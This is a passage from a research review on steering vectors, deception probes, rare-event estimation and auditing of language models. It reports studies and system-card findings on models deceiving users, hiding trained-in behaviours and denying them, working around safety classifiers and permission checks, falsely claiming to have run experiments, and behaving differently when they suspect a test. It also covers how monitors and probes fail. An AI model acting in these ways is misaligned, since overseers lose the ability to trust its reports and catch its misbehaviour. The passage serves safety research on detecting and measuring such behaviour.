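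The effect of steering also depends on the type of text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for evil from base models, using either descriptions of a character or dialogue. The direction from descriptions raised the evil score by 21.5 points when the steered model wrote dialogue, but by only 6.7 points when it wrote narration. The direction from dialogue raised the score by 18.8 points in dialogue and 3.7 points in narration. Evil directions can therefore affect types of text other than the one they came from, which suggests that they represent more than a single literary style, but the size of the effect varies a great deal.

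The objection holds only if acted and real misbehaviour have different causes, and they may not. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature, for instance, is associated with both fictional villains and emergent misalignment, which models show without being prompted to misbehave.

The link looks weaker in another model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) examined a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had become misaligned after training on risky financial advice, and compared the main feature behind the misalignment with an evil direction extracted from persona prompts. Their cosine similarity was low, at 0.171, though every other feature the paper found was less similar to the evil direction. The main feature was about as similar to a direction for a refusal persona (0.175), so the overlap may have little to do with malice. *Delta-Crosscoder* suggests that the feature combines several kinds of misbehaviour, which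 would make it less similar to any single persona direction.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

A more direct test compares behaviour that a prompt requests with the same behaviour when nothing requests it. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, did this for deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt gave the model a role and a fact, and a user then asked about that fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate (state something false) or to omit (leave out relevant truths). In one case, the model played a fleet operator whose self-driving vehicle had needed remote help, and the user asked whether the vehicle had completed the delivery by itself.

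In the spontaneous set, the prompt gave the model a motive to deceive instead of an instruction to do so. In one prompt, the model compiled a factory's safety log, and reporting that a failed guard had injured a worker would bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, classified the responses as honest or deceptive.

Luikham then computed difference-in-means directions for fabrication and omission in both the instructed and spontaneous settings. With activations from the response, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 by chance. Squaring the cosine gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, which is 27% for fabrication and 19% for omission. Instructed and spontaneous deception therefore have something in common, but most of each direction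 is specific to its setting.

Probes transferred better in one direction than in the other. The scores below are balanced accuracies, the average of a probe's accuracy on honest responses and its accuracy on deceptive ones, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.980 |
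| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.934 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.893 |

The probe in the last row missed about 18% of spontaneous deceptions, compared with 9% for the probe trained on spontaneous examples. It was also the best of several attempts: probes trained the same way at two earlier layers did no better than chance on spontaneous deception, although instructed deception was perfectly detectable there. Probes trained on instructed deception to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty transferred worse still, correctly labelling only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

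A simple example shows how this asymmetry could arise. Suppose one entry of the activations tracks deception and another tracks obedience to an instruction to deceive. Spontaneous deception changes these entries by (1, 0) and instructed deception by (1, 2). The two changes have a cosine similarity of 0.45, close to what Luikham measured. A probe trained on spontaneous deception has to use the first entry, which also works for instructed deception. A probe trained on instructed deception will rely mainly on the second entry, because it changes more than the first, but that entry doesn't change in spontaneous deception.

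Luikham offers two other explanations. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them will easily find the stronger ones. Or the judge's labelling errors in the spontaneous set may have kept the probe from relying on quirks of the setting.

Work on other lie detectors favours the explanation based on obedience. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from three models. Half were true answers from the ordinary assistant, and half were false answers from personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes separated the two groups well, but the persona prompt alone was enough to identify the false answers. When the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt, the score of one probe trained on instructions to be honest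 or dishonest fell from 0.862 to 0.438 in Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance.

They also wrote tasks in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. On these tasks, seven of the eight probes tended to rate the wrong answers as more truthful. One of the seven, the honesty direction of Zou and colleagues, scored 0.069. Better training data can solve this problem. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on cases where the model was told to answer falsely, so that true answers disobeyed the instruction. This probe scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

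*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that certain probes detect whether the prompt calls for deception, not whether the model's answer is deceptive. Such a probe could still be useful for flagging instructions to deceive.

### Why instructed directions steer better

For steering, the instructed directions mostly had the advantage. These are the judge's deception scores, from 0 to 100, when Luikham steered the model on spontaneous prompts:

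| Steering | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 49.7 |
| Instructed direction added | 84.8 | 75.5 |
| Spontaneous direction added | 45.9 | 87.8 |
| Instructed direction subtracted | 1.3 | 17.4 |
| Spontaneous direction subtracted | 3.6 | 14.0 |

Adding random directions of the same length barely changed the fabrication score, which stayed between 3.9 and 7.3. The instructed directions also worked better on instructed prompts. When the prompt told the model to be honest, adding the instructed direction raised fabrication to 78.3, while the spontaneous direction raised it only to 22.4.

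Omission on spontaneous prompts was the exception, with the spontaneous direction better at both producing and preventing omissions. The unsteered model already left things out in many of these scenarios but seldom fabricated, so Luikham probably had better natural examples of omission. On instructed prompts, the two omission directions were about equally good at producing omissions (82.1 and 80.9), but the instructed one was much better at preventing them.

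Luikham suggests that instructed directions steer more strongly because instructed deception is more explicit, or "loud", inside the model. However, all the directions had the same length during steering, so a bigger difference in activations can't by itself explain the stronger effect. In the two-entry example, the instructed direction should be the weaker one, because most of its length represents obedience. Its greater strength suggests that the obedience part also causes deception, perhaps because the steered model behaves as if its prompt had told it to lie. Steering would then change behaviour through a process that spontaneous deception doesn't involve.

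Because spontaneous fabrication was so rare, Luikham also analysed separately the cases where the unsteered model had fabricated. Subtracting the instructed direction made 96.6% of these responses honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86.2% honest. Those percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29 cases, so the difference is hardly meaningful. Random directions had the same effect in 35% of cases on average, so many of the fabrications were easy to disturb.

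Probing and steering also differed in which token position worked best. Probes generally did best on the response, while steering did best with directions from the last token of the prompt. A linear probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception at that token scored only 0.530, so it could barely predict whether the model was about to deceive, but adding a direction from the same position could make the model deceive.

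A monitor that reads only the prompt would therefore miss most spontaneous deception in this model. A researcher also can't choose a position for steering by checking where a probe is most accurate. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work that found a similar gap for sycophancy. In that work, probes could detect sycophancy in the residual stream, but steering there along the probes' directions failed, and sycophancy could be controlled only through a few attention heads.

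The last prompt token is also where instructed and spontaneous deception looked least alike. At the layer for which Luikham gives figures, the cosine similarity between their directions was 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission. Steering took place at earlier layers, where the similarity may differ, but it seems that two almost unrelated directions can both make a model deceive.

The model may still be acting in the spontaneous set, however. The prompts give it a part in a story and an obvious reason to lie, and Smith and colleagues warn that models may treat such scenarios as role-play. Luikham may therefore have compared responses to an explicit instruction with responses to a strong hint. GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios, no one separately checked how realistic they were, and all the results come from one model released in 2024. The judge was reasonably accurate, agreeing with a human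 rater on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings in a sample of 120.

### Does steering use the model's own mechanism?

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, looked for two circuits in Qwen2.5-7B, where a circuit is a set of connections between a model's components that together produce some effect. The reconstruction circuit consists of the earlier connections that give an activation its projection onto a direction, and the transmission circuit consists of the later connections that carry the effect of steering to the output. Steering bypasses the reconstruction circuit because the researcher adds the projection directly, so it can work even if the unsteered model produces the behaviour in some other way.

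For refusal, the direction seems close to the model's own mechanism. Disabling the most important earlier connections made the model much less inclined to refuse harmful requests, and restoring only the projection onto the refusal direction reversed 94.2% of that drop.

Sycophancy was different. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu lowered its average score from 80.2 to 38.7 by steering against a persona direction extracted with Chen and colleagues' method. Nearly all of this effect was produced by 2,998 connections, about 4% of the candidates. Restricting the steering to these connections gave a score of 39.4, while disabling them returned it to 80.0.

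They then looked for the connections that produce sycophancy when the model is prompted for it without steering. With only about 10,000 of these connections kept, the sycophancy score was 27.4, compared with 82.0 for the intact model. With about 100,000, it was 75.1, compared with 80.5 for the intact model. The counts for steering and prompting aren't strictly comparable, because the searches covered different parts of the model. Still, a compact circuit for steering doesn't guarantee that the behaviour itself has one.

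They also measured how much of the prompted behaviour depends on the direction. If v has length one, we can split any activation h into its projection onto v and a remainder r that is perpendicular to v:

h = (h · v)v + r

They recorded activations for the same questions under a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic instruction. Then they replaced parts of the sycophantic activations with the corresponding parts of the non-sycophantic ones, and measured how far the model's preference for sycophantic answers fell. The percentages are shares of the difference that the two instructions had made:

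| Part replaced | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| Projection onto v | 29.7% |
| Remainder r | 48.5% |
| Whole activation | 80.8% |

These interventions were separate, so the first two effects needn't add up to the third. The persona direction accounted for less than a third of the effect, even though it came from the same kind of contrast between instructions. Both sets of activations came from instructed behaviour, so the experiment can't measure how much the direction contributes to spontaneous sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues' sceptical personas reduce sycophancy along an almost unrelated direction, which also suggests that a direction can control a behaviour without being its usual cause.

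### How a character talks

Directions extracted from acted responses may represent how a character talks better than what the character is like. Evidence for this comes from the dialogue test by Geng and colleagues, which compared the directions' readings of fictional characters' lines with the volunteers' ratings.

Across the 195 traits whose relationships to other traits in the model best matched people's judgements, the median correlation with the ratings was 0.403, somewhat higher than across all traits. The correlation was positive for 93% of characters and reached 0.77 for Michael Corleone in *The Godfather*. The quotations contained almost no explicit trait words, so the directions must respond to something subtler than vocabulary. However, the model may have recognised some famous lines and drawn on what it had read about the speaker.

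As with Little John, the failures occurred with characters whose speech differs from their nature. Aladdin's clever talk looked studious and disciplined, although people think of him as a spontaneous joker. Denny Crane, a lawyer in decline, came across as focused and precise because he speaks so confidently.

This is a particular problem for detecting deceit, because a good liar tries to sound trustworthy. A model's activations might still reveal more about it when it writes a lie than when it reads someone else's, since they must then also guide what it writes next. Geng and colleagues tested only reading. They also note that their comparison is structural, not causal, so it can't show whether the model uses these directions to determine how a character behaves.

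### Do choices change as well as words?

In the games that Sun and Zhang used, steering Qwen2.5-7B towards altruism made it give away more money, so the steering changed the model's decisions as well as its writing style. Its reasoning also changed. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer under strong negative steering and almost never under strong positive steering, while "kind" went from almost never to about once per answer.

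Forgiveness is a better test, because steering made the model's words more forgiving but its choices less so. Under strong steering, the model sent only around $30 to the player who had betrayed it, as a cautious sign of trust. Without steering, it tended to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and consider the possible gains. Steering also made its choices less forgiving in games about punishing others and choosing partners. The direction seems to have captured how people talk about forgiveness more than a willingness to take the risk of trusting again.

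In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test of models' self-reports and choices, using four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. The models decided how many cards to turn over in one task and how far to inflate a balloon in another. In both, going further increased the reward but risked a loss. The models also answered one questionnaire about personality and another about willingness to take risks. The researchers applied the same steering during the tasks and the questionnaires. They counted an effect only if it exceeded the average for random directions by more than 3.5 standard deviations.

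They compared nine ways of extracting a direction, which they grouped by the source of the examples:

| Source of the direction | Tests where choices changed | Tests where self-descriptions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the particular task | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own riskier and safer choices | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Descriptions of risk-takers or personality types | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

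The last group includes a persona direction based on Chen and colleagues' method, for which the models answered as someone "risk-seeking and bold". Most directions in this group changed how the models described themselves, but none reliably changed what the models did, even with much stronger steering. Task instructions seemed to affect both self-descriptions and choices, but much of their effect on choices came from cues about quantity, such as telling the model to turn over as many cards as possible. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed such cues from the directions, only 32% of their effect on choices remained.

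Directions derived from the model's own choices had by far the largest effect on behaviour, but only 7% of that effect carried over from one task to the other. They apparently represented how to play a particular game rather than a general tendency to take risks. Kocielnik and colleagues could also combine directions to make a model take more risks while describing itself as more cautious, or the reverse, so a steered model's description of itself is poor evidence of what it will do.

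Altruism steering changed choices, but risk-persona steering didn't. The model is unlikely to be the reason, because both studies included Qwen2.5-7B. One possible reason is that Sun and Zhang extracted their direction from dilemmas about giving and helping, which closely resemble a decision about sharing money. Describing a bold person has less in common with deciding whether to turn over cards. Sun and Zhang also asked the model to justify its decision, and any altruistic reasoning it wrote first could have influenced the amount. Kocielnik and colleagues measured the probabilities of the possible answers directly, so no written reasoning could influence them.

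### What successful steering shows

If adding a direction makes a model deceive users and random directions of the same length don't, the direction can cause deception in that model on similar prompts. This doesn't show that the model tends to deceive without steering. In Luikham's spontaneous scenarios, the fabrication score was 84.8 with steering and 6.2 without it, and only the lower figure describes the unmodified model. To estimate the unmodified model's rate from steered responses, researchers have to reweight them to correct for the steering.

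Subtracting a direction gives somewhat better evidence about the model's normal behaviour. When Luikham subtracted the instructed omission direction, spontaneous omission fell from 49.7 to 17.4, so the direction affects something that matters for it. But a strong enough push towards honesty could reduce spontaneous omission even if its cause lies in another direction.

Several controls would make it easier to tell an imitation from the behaviour itself:

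- Extract a second direction from cases where nothing in the prompt requests the behaviour, and compare how both directions detect and steer it.
- Use the same persona prompt for good and bad responses, and include cases where the model has to disobey in order to tell the truth.
- Include wrongdoers who sound ordinary and harmless characters who sound menacing. A direction for malice should separate them by their actions.
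- Change the scenario so that the lie no longer has a purpose, for instance because the user already knows the truth. Smith and colleagues recommend such variations because a model that lies in order to mislead should then stop, while one that is reciting a part may carry on.
- Score decisions separately from the text around them, and compare both with the effect of random directions.
- Take spontaneous examples and replace only their projection onto the direction with its value from honest examples, then measure how much of the behaviour disappears.

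The replacement test would be the most informative because it measures how much a direction contributes to behaviour the model shows unprompted. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu have done it for instructed sycophancy. Repeating it on Luikham's spontaneous deceptions would show whether the component they share with instructed deception helps cause them.

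## Can a steered model show how often the unsteered model misbehaves?

A researcher can correct for steering by running each steered response through the original model, calculating how likely that model was to write it, and adjusting the count of misbehaviours accordingly. When the correction works, the researcher can estimate how often the original model misbehaves from far fewer samples than direct testing needs.

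This matters most for rare behaviour. If people send a model a billion queries a day and one response in a million is harmful, the model gives a thousand harmful responses a day. A test that found nothing harmful in 10,000 responses would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, so there could still be up to about 300,000 harmful responses a day.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports failures this rare. Monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The card also considers a model that deliberately misbehaves with very low probability. Such a model could avoid misbehaving in a small test and still misbehave a few times after release.

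### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained chat models 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without disguising them. They first took one "greedy" answer to each request, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Then they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, and a judge model scored all of them for harm. These are the shares of requests that received at least one harmful answer:

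| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling also changed which models looked safest. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but the order reversed at around 1,000 samples per request.

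The 74.0% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not the share of answers that were harmful. The judge's errors also add up over so many answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that the judge is better than that, since a false-alarm rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have produced a higher figure. But the judge could make more mistakes on one model's refusals than on another's.

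### Correcting for the steering

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a statistical method called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes response x, and q(x) the probability that the steered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The rate we want is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible responses. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

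rate = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the steered model's responses, with each one weighted by p(x)/q(x). To estimate it, the researcher draws N responses from the steered model and calculates:

estimate = (1/N) × (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the responses that show the behaviour)

Both probabilities are easy to compute. A model assigns a probability to each token in a response, and the probability of the whole response is the product of these.

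Suppose the original model flatters in 1 of 1,000 responses and the steered model in half. If steering makes every flattering response 500 times more likely, each one gets a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. Among 1,000 steered responses, about 500 will be flattering, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.001, which is the true rate. In 1,000 responses from the original model, a researcher would expect only one flattering response and would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

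Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, derive a formula that shows how much such a correction can save. If r is the steered model's rate, the squared relative error of the estimate is on average:

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

D measures how unevenly steering raises the probabilities of responses that show the behaviour. It is zero if steering multiplies all these probabilities by the same factor. In the example, r is 0.5 and D is zero, so 1,000 steered responses give a typical error of about 3%. With ordinary sampling, r is 0.001, and the same precision would require about a million responses. In practice, steering reduces the number of responses needed by much less than this, because D is never zero.

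### When the weights go wrong

The correction works only if the steered model can write every example of the behaviour that the original can. If the original sometimes flatters by leaving out a criticism and the steered model never does, the estimate will omit that kind of flattery, however many steered responses are sampled. Language models give every token some probability, so a response is impossible only if the sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, but a response that the steered model almost never writes causes nearly as much trouble in practice.

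Suppose the original model flatters by gushing in 5 responses out of 10,000 and by tactful omission in another 5. Steering raises gushing to half of all responses but lowers omission to one in a million. Gushing responses therefore get a weight of 0.001 and omissions a weight of 500. In 999 out of 1,000 experiments with 1,000 samples each, no omission appears and the estimate is about 0.0005. In the remaining experiment, a single omission pushes the estimate above 0.5. The estimate is correct on average, but a single experiment will almost always give half the true rate.

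Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage and point out that it is hard to detect. If the rare omission hasn't appeared in the sample, the weights are all about equal and the estimate looks precise. Measuring how uneven the observed weights are can't rule out that the sample is missing an important kind of response.

Strong steering makes under-coverage worse, because it moves the model away from the text that the original would write. Small differences in token probability also multiply over a long response. If the steered model gives each token 10% less probability than the original does, a response of 100 tokens gets a weight of about 38,000. Many of the steered model's most blatant responses get weights close to zero because the original would hardly ever write them, so even constant misbehaviour by the steered model can provide little information about the original.

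Angell and colleagues keep the two models close in two ways. They can let the steered model write only the opening of a response and have the original finish it, in which case the later tokens cancel out of the weight. They can also mix the original model's probabilities into the steered model's at every token:

q(mixed) = (1 − α) q(steered) + α p

Here α is the original model's share of the mixture, not the steering coefficient. Mixing guarantees that the steered model can write anything the original can. It also limits each token's weight to 1/α, but these limits multiply across tokens, so they do little to limit the weight of a long response. With α at 0.5, the limit is 2 for one token and 2¹⁰⁰ for a hundred tokens.

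Mixing whole responses would give a much firmer limit. If the researcher took half the responses from each model, no weight could exceed 2. In the example, the tactful omission would get a weight of just under 2 instead of 500 and appear in about a fifth of the experiments. The estimate would still be rough, but it could no longer jump from 0.0005 to 0.5.

Angell and colleagues choose the steering strength, the share of mixing and the point where the original model takes over by generating responses under many random settings. They then pick the settings that make the harmful responses most probable, giving more weight to responses the original model is more likely to write. For the harmful requests, they chose the settings using a tenth of the requests and applied them to all of them. The chosen settings gave the lowest error for every model tested.

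### How accurate are the estimates?

For the harmful requests, Angell and colleagues made the steered model using a refusal direction rather than a persona direction. Estimates from 1,000 steered responses mostly agreed with those from 10,000 unsteered ones. Overall, they report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

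They used persona vectors to estimate how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave sycophantic or hallucinated responses. For each trait, they took 20 leading but harmless questions from Chen and colleagues. In one, the user calls nine-to-five work schedules outdated and asks whether the model agrees, and in another, the user asks about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. A response counted as showing the trait if the judge scored it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. At every sample size, the steered estimates were at least as close to the 10,000-sample reference as ordinary estimates were. Steering helped most with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions.

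The size of the reference sample limits what these comparisons can establish. If the true rate of harmful responses is 1 in 10,000, a reference of 10,000 samples has a 37% chance of containing none. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful responses in the reference, so the comparison doesn't cover the rarest cases. The method still produces estimates for those cases, including a Phi-4 rate of 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm.

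An independent test was less favourable. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 samples per run and averaged five runs:

| Type of harmful request | Rate in the original model | Rate in the steered model | Corrected estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 1.79% | 31% |
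| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 2.13% | 44% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 0.57% | 129% |

The steered model was supposed to give harmful answers much more often than the original, but for two of the three types it gave them less often. Liu and colleagues therefore seem to have tested a version whose steering hardly worked, and a better-tuned version might have done well. Their results still show that the method depends on good tuning. Ordinary sampling with the same 5,120 responses would typically have been off by only 9%, 7% and 28% for the three types.

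Liu and colleagues propose a method that doesn't alter the model. The model writes many responses in parallel, pausing at regular intervals. At each pause, the method copies some unfinished responses and drops others, to use more samples on those that could still become harmful. It adjusts the responses' weights so that the total probability stays the same. Early in a response, when a judge has little text to assess, the method groups the unfinished responses by their activations. Its errors for the three types of request were 14%, 16% and 26%, better than the steered estimates but not clearly better than ordinary sampling. For a much rarer event, a toxic passage in a story by a very small model, the best version of the method needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling.

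Leaving the model unaltered also lets the researcher reuse the samples if the definition of harm changes. In the small story model, Angell and colleagues' method was off by 3% for the definition it was tuned to. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition to include milder toxicity and reused the same samples, the error grew to 58%, because the altered model had mainly generated the most toxic stories. Liu and colleagues' own method stayed within about 2% with most of the settings they tried.

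Yang and colleagues targeted much rarer events. They point out that the steered approach first needs examples of the behaviour, which are difficult to collect if it hardly ever occurs. They instead train a copy of the model towards the event, using a score that rises as the event becomes more likely, and penalise the copy for departing too far from the original.

They tested this mainly on whether a particular word appears in a response, because they could calculate the true rates of such events accurately. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method needed on average more than 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate in 95% of runs, which is precise enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. But the models were small, and there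 is no ready-made score for flattery as there is for whether a word appears.

### From one question to a whole deployment

A model's rate of misbehaviour on one question may not apply to another. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a request could change a model's rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. A developer therefore needs estimates for many questions.

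If F(τ) is the share of questions for which the model's rate is at most τ, the chance that n new questions include at least one with a higher rate is:

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 99.9% of questions stay below the threshold, 1,000 new questions have a 63% chance of including at least one above it. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and used it to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, with good results. The random split made this easier than predicting a real deployment, because rewordings of the same request could end up in both parts. Real users also change the kinds of questions they ask over time.

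The researcher also needs access to the model's weights to steer the model and calculate the probabilities. The judge has to recognise the behaviour, and a capable model might misbehave in ways the judge can't detect. False alarms can distort the estimate even more. If the judge wrongly flags one ordinary response with a weight of 1, that adds 0.001 to an estimate from 1,000 samples, which equals the true rate in the flattery example.

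Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single questions, with models that don't write out their reasoning, but they explain how to extend it to reasoning models and conversations. For a reasoning model, the weight would include the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer. For a conversation, the researcher would multiply the weights for all the model's turns and use another model to play the user. In both cases, each weight would cover many more tokens, so the weights would probably become more uneven.

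Importance sampling partly addresses the concern that a persona direction captures only an imitation of the behaviour. If the steered model flatters theatrically in a way the original never would, those responses get weights close to zero and hardly affect the estimate. But the steered model must still produce the subtler flattery that the original does write, so under-coverage remains a problem.

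### Behaviours nobody has named

These methods all require the researcher to say what counts as misbehaviour. But a model may have learned a behaviour that no one thought to test for, especially if the behaviour appears only in unusual circumstances.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a model to describe such behaviours itself. They start with a fine-tuned model and its fine-tuning data. They take the model's mean activation just before it responds to prompts from that data, and subtract its mean activation just before it responds to ordinary prompts. This gives a direction for whatever the fine-tuning taught, which nobody needs to know in advance.

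They then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the model answers general questions such as whether anything is unusual about how it responds. The training rewards activations that point partly along the behaviour direction. This reward alone could make the model perform the behaviour, such as answering in French, instead of reporting that it sometimes does so. A second direction, which separates describing a behaviour from performing it, keeps the model to plain descriptions.

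Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the adapter on seven versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviours and one without. One version switched to French whenever a secret marker appeared in the prompt. Another added poisonous ingredients to fish recipes. They asked each model 100 questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour.

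The new adapter's average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for Introspection Adapters, an earlier method that trains one adapter on many models with known behaviours and then applies it to new ones. The earlier method was erratic, succeeding on every question for a model that inserts French phrases into English answers but on none for the model that switches to French entirely. Across all eight models, it named a wrong behaviour in 59% of answers. The new adapter did so in 29%, so an auditor would still have to check every report.

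Some evidence suggests that the reports come from the model's internal state and don't simply repeat its fine-tuning data. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the French-switching model at five points in its fine-tuning. The success rate was at most 8% before the model had properly learned to switch and rose above 50% once it had, although the fine-tuning data was the same. Replacing the behaviour direction with a random one produced no correct reports.

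Some self-reports described behaviour beyond what was in the fine-tuning data. One model, trained to give false answers to trivia questions, began giving false answers more widely. A judge model classified 420 of its 500 self-reports as describing this general tendency. Independent raters who checked a sample of such classifications from across the study agreed with only about 30% of them, so the real number is probably much lower. The earlier method produced no such reports for this model.

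Kutsyk and Zieliński tried steering the model as it answered, without training an adapter, but this didn't produce the same effect in the one model they tested. The adapter also rarely helps an auditor find out when a behaviour occurs, because the model often describes the behaviour correctly but invents the trigger.

The method also can't be directly applied to most trained-away behaviours. It requires the data that taught the behaviour, and for flattery that data is spread across all the pretraining data. All seven hidden behaviours came from recent fine-tuning on examples, so it isn't known whether the method would work for behaviours learned through reinforcement learning.

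### Steering in audits and pre-release tests

An auditor without the fine-tuning data can instead steer the model towards honesty and question it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for testing this, each of which hides one of 14 behaviours and denies it when asked. A language model acting as the investigator tries to discover the behaviour, using tools that can include a steered copy of the model being tested.

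In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the investigator found the hidden behaviour in 42% to 44% of cases without steering when testing the Llama 3.3 70B versions trained to resist confessing. This fell to 35% to 39% with the benchmark's original honesty steering and rose to 83% to 91% with the paper's own version. The new version changed both the examples used to extract the honesty direction and how it applied the steering, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed. The drop with the original steering shows that adding a badly made direction can make an audit less accurate. *SteerCheck* (2026), which examines how reliable steering is in audits, also found that some of its checks failed and that effects depended on the model.

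Anthropic has used steering before releases mainly to deal with models that recognise tests. In about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, wrote that it suspected a test or refused to answer. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that researchers steered against internal features for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but the steered model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Steering therefore gave a rough indication that some, but not all, of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

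In 2026, Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 with three steering vectors. Steering increased deception and important omissions slightly more than it had in previous models, but the effect was still modest. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still showed significant awareness of being evaluated and didn't always put it into words.

These experiments use steering for almost the opposite purpose to importance sampling. Angell and colleagues want the unsteered model's rate on a given prompt, so they correct for the steering. Anthropic suspects that the unsteered model's rate in a test is misleading and hopes that the steered model behaves more like the released one, but no weighting formula can check whether it does. Steering might remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested, but it might also make the model less cautious in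 general. Comparing the steered results with those from random vectors of the same size, and with the model's behaviour in real use, would help to distinguish these effects.

Steering towards traits other than malice can also reveal causes of misbehaviour that a tester wouldn't have thought to look for. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that vectors for positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions had the opposite effect.

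The white-box part of the alignment assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, used natural language autoencoders instead of steering. These translate activations into short descriptions. In one case, an early version of the model wrote that a game strategy had won "in my runs", though it hadn't run anything. The descriptions at those words included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Anthropic applied the method mostly to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the results can help explain known misbehaviour but can't be used to estimate how often misbehaviour occurs.

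## Can the same directions keep unwanted behaviour down?

A direction that brings out flattery or malice can also help suppress it. Developers can monitor a model's projection onto the direction, correct the activations while the model is in use, or apply the direction during training so that the model doesn't learn the trait. The main objection is that a behaviour may have several internal causes, so blocking one direction might hide the behaviour from tests without removing what produces it.

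### Monitoring

A monitor averages the activations over a response, projects the average onto the direction and raises an alarm if the result crosses a threshold. The warning sign is a rise along a direction for malice, or a fall along the Assistant Axis, which points towards the model's default character.

In one conversation reported by Lu and colleagues, such a reading tracked a model's behaviour as it worsened and then partly improved. The user asked Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and the projection dropped as the model began giving unethical advice. It recovered gradually as the user asked for ordinary explanations. Once it was back in the normal range, the model refused the next harmful request in half of the samples, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones. Across many conversations, however, the link between projection and harm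 was only moderate.

When malicious responses are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose one response in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of harmless responses. In a million responses, it will raise about 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. A developer would need a second check that takes little compute, such as a judge model run only on the flagged responses.

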